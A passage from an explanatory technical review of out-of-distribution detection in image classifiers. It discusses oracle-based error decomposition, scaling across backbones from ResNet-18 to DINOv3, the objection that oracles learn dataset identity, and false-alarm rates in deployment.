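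To separate the two errors, Li and colleagues use oracles, which are detectors given information that a real one would lack. The linear oracle is a classifier trained to separate ID features from novel ones and tested on other images from the same two datasets. The PCA oracle is a Mahalanobis distance restricted to the directions in which the combined ID and novel features vary most. It keeps 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gives the highest AUROC on the novel set in question. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance splits into three parts:

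$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{linear}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{PCA}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{linear}} - A_{\text{PCA}})}_{\text{other}}$$

On four ImageNet-1k classifiers, the PCA oracle improved on the ordinary distance by more than 10 points on average. On the two ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear oracle. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also designed to discount irrelevant variation, but they use only ID data, and on the ViTs they helped little or made detection worse.

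The best directions also depend on the novel data. On a ViT-S, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD significantly worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Building either oracle requires examples of the novel inputs that the detector will later receive.

### Twelve models, from ResNet-18 to ViT-G

For the scaling experiment, Li and colleagues compared twelve backbones, with ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data and ImageNet-OOD as the novel data. The backbones ranged in size from a ResNet-18 to DINOv2 ViT-G/14 and included ViTs pretrained with labels, DINO and CLIP. For each backbone, they took the best of six scores: the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances, maximum softmax, maximum logit, energy and ViM.

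The linear oracle's error fell very slowly across these models. Even with examples of the novel dataset, it still misranked more than 5% of ID-OOD pairs with ViT-G. The best of the six scores did much worse than the linear oracle on every backbone. The PCA oracle closed much of this gap, which suggests that irrelevant features cause much of the remaining error. It also clearly beat the best score on Textures and iNaturalist.

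The table shows how far confidence scores improved. It gives FPR95 for five of the fourteen backbones in a related comparison.

| Backbone | ImageNet-OOD: softmax | ImageNet-OOD: maximum logit | Textures: softmax | Textures: maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
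| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

The maximum logit's error on ImageNet-OOD almost halves from ResNet-18 to ViT-G, but ViT-G still accepts nearly half of the novel images. The backbones also differ in pretraining data and objective, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. Much of ViT-G's 34.4% error on Textures may not be real error, since about a quarter of the images contain in-distribution objects.

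DINOv2's result on ImageNet-OOD may be too favourable, because its training data included the classes that the test treats as novel. Li and colleagues separately tested 54 classifiers, and those pretrained on ImageNet-21k were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than others of similar accuracy.

### Is the oracle a fair standard?

The linear oracle can use anything that sets one novel dataset apart, even if it has nothing to do with novelty. Suppose the dogs in the CIFAR-10 example have exactly the same features as the cats, and the ID data contain equal numbers of airplanes, cats and trucks. The oracle learns to give cat-like images a high score. Each dog outranks every airplane and truck and ties with the cats, so the AUROC is $\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12$, or 83%. A distance score that treats the three classes alike gets 50%.

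The 33-point gap exists only because the oracle learned where this novel class would land. If the next novel class landed on the trucks instead, the same oracle would rank it below the cats and level with the other two classes, and its AUROC would be 33%.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect on 11 ImageNet classifiers and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100. They trained two versions of a linear classifier to separate ID from novel features. The first version's training data included other images from the novel dataset used for testing, as with Li and colleagues' linear oracle. The second version's novel training data came only from the other novel datasets. The table gives the average AUROC of both versions and, for comparison, of a score that uses no novel data.

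| Detector | ImageNet-1k | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, same novel dataset in training and testing | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Linear classifier, test dataset held out | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| Score without novel data | 89.1% | 80.8% |

The comparison score is a variant of the unit-length Mahalanobis distance. It equals the logarithm of the smallest squared distance to a class mean minus the logarithm of the variance of the squared distances to all the classes.

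On ImageNet, holding out the test dataset shrank the linear classifier's lead over this score from 9.8 points to 2.5. On CIFAR-100, it turned a 13.7-point lead into a 6.1-point deficit. So most of the apparent room for improvement came from recognising a particular dataset. Lee and Kang also found that the drop was several times larger when the classifier's inputs revealed which ID class an image resembled, as in the example with dogs and cats.

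The source of the images may be another clue. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that the images in NINCO and ImageNet-OOD were collected differently from those in ImageNet-1k. So they may differ from the ID images in ways unrelated to their content.

These objections apply to the gap between the oracle and the best score, but not to the oracle's own error. If a classifier trained on examples of the novel dataset still misranks 5% of pairs, a detector without such examples is unlikely to do better. An exception is a novel class that lies between ID classes, like point B between the cats and dogs, which the maximum softmax flags but no straight boundary can isolate. This limitation of linear oracles seems minor in practice, since replacing Lee and Kang's linear classifier with a two-hidden-layer network raised the ImageNet result only from 98.9% to 99.1%.

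Lee and Kang's results are consistent with Li and colleagues' claim that directions useful for detecting one novel dataset often fail on another. Any detector built without the right novel examples faces this problem, not only supervised classifiers. Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but such methods would need some assumption about what novel inputs look like.

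Their own test of an extra "novel" class shows how narrow such an assumption can be. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of novelty. It recognised bottles and cans as novel but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Replies and newer evidence

Few published papers reply to the argument. *Decodable but Not Detectable* discusses it directly and reports a similar gap, in documents, text and images, between a linear classifier trained with novel labels and the best detector without them. The gap was 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and mostly 2 to 10 points for near-OOD inputs, with a maximum of 28.7 points for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. The linear classifier was again trained on the novel class it was tested on, so Lee and Kang's objection applies here too.

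The paper also gives a reason for the gap. When novel inputs are a shifted copy of Gaussian ID data, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the shift, measured in ID standard deviations, but not on its direction. Without novel examples, the detector can't give extra weight to the direction of the shift.

A distance score can also rank novel inputs as more familiar than ID inputs, as it sometimes did on BEiT's features before labelled training. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) treated ordinary tweets as ID and hateful tweets of matched length as novel, and used nine features that describe how a text's representation changes across the layers of Qwen3-0.6B. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 64.4%, while distance from the ID data had an AUROC of 44.4%, which is below chance.

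The hateful tweets were centred farther from the ID reference than ordinary tweets but clustered more tightly, so individual hateful tweets were often closer to it. Giving both groups the same spread raised the AUROC to 54.5%. The ranking did not reverse for spam or jailbreak prompts. All the language models tested were small (at most 4 billion parameters), and hateful tweets are not a new kind of text for them, so this is a weaker parallel to novel image classes.

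Results from newer image backbones weaken part of Li and colleagues' argument. Self-supervised pretraining keeps image detail that training on labels does not require, so it should reduce errors caused by indistinguishable features. Barkley and colleagues found that frozen DINOv3 models improved on near-OOD images with each increase in size and showed no sign of the very slow progress that Li and colleagues describe.

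However, Barkley and colleagues did not use an oracle, and they tested on different novel images with only 200 ID classes. Their results therefore don't establish which of the two errors fell. Their two detectors gave similar results on the largest backbone, but both used only ID data, so both may have performed well below the linear oracle. They also say that harder shifts remain untested.

The 655 novel images from ImageNet's validation set are a harder test, and they avoid the problem of image source. Even DINOv3-7B accepts 64.4% of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight image-text models, all of which had an FPR95 of at least 87.0% with scores based only on the ID class names. No combination of model and detector had an FPR95 below 51%, even when the image-text models were given names of possible novel classes.

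Some of these errors are understandable. In 358 of the 655 images, the object is closely related to the original ImageNet class, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. The people who checked the images for ImageNet had also accepted them as examples of the ID classes.

### What the error means in use

The share of flagged inputs that are novel depends on how common novel inputs are, as well as on FPR95. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel and the detector has an FPR95 of 30%, it flags 70 of the 100 novel inputs and misses the other 30. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, because its threshold accepts 95% of them. Only 70 of the 565 flagged inputs, or 12.4%, are novel.

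The table gives the same calculation for other error rates, including 44.8% for DINOv2 ViT-G on ImageNet-OOD and 64.4% for DINOv3-7B on the 655 validation images.

| FPR95 | Novel inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | Share of flags that are novel | Novel inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 495 | 16.8% | 0 |
| 30% | 70 | 495 | 12.4% | 30 |
| 44.8% | 55 | 495 | 10.0% | 45 |
| 64.4% | 36 | 495 | 6.7% | 64 |

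A better backbone mainly reduces the number of novel inputs missed. If 1% of inputs are novel, even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise about five false alarms for every correct one, because the threshold still flags 5% of ID inputs. With an FPR95 of 30%, half of the flags would be correct only if about one input in 15 were novel. At the 1% rate, the operator would have to accept about 99.3% of ID inputs to cut false alarms to 70 per 10,000 inputs, and this looser threshold would also miss more novel inputs.
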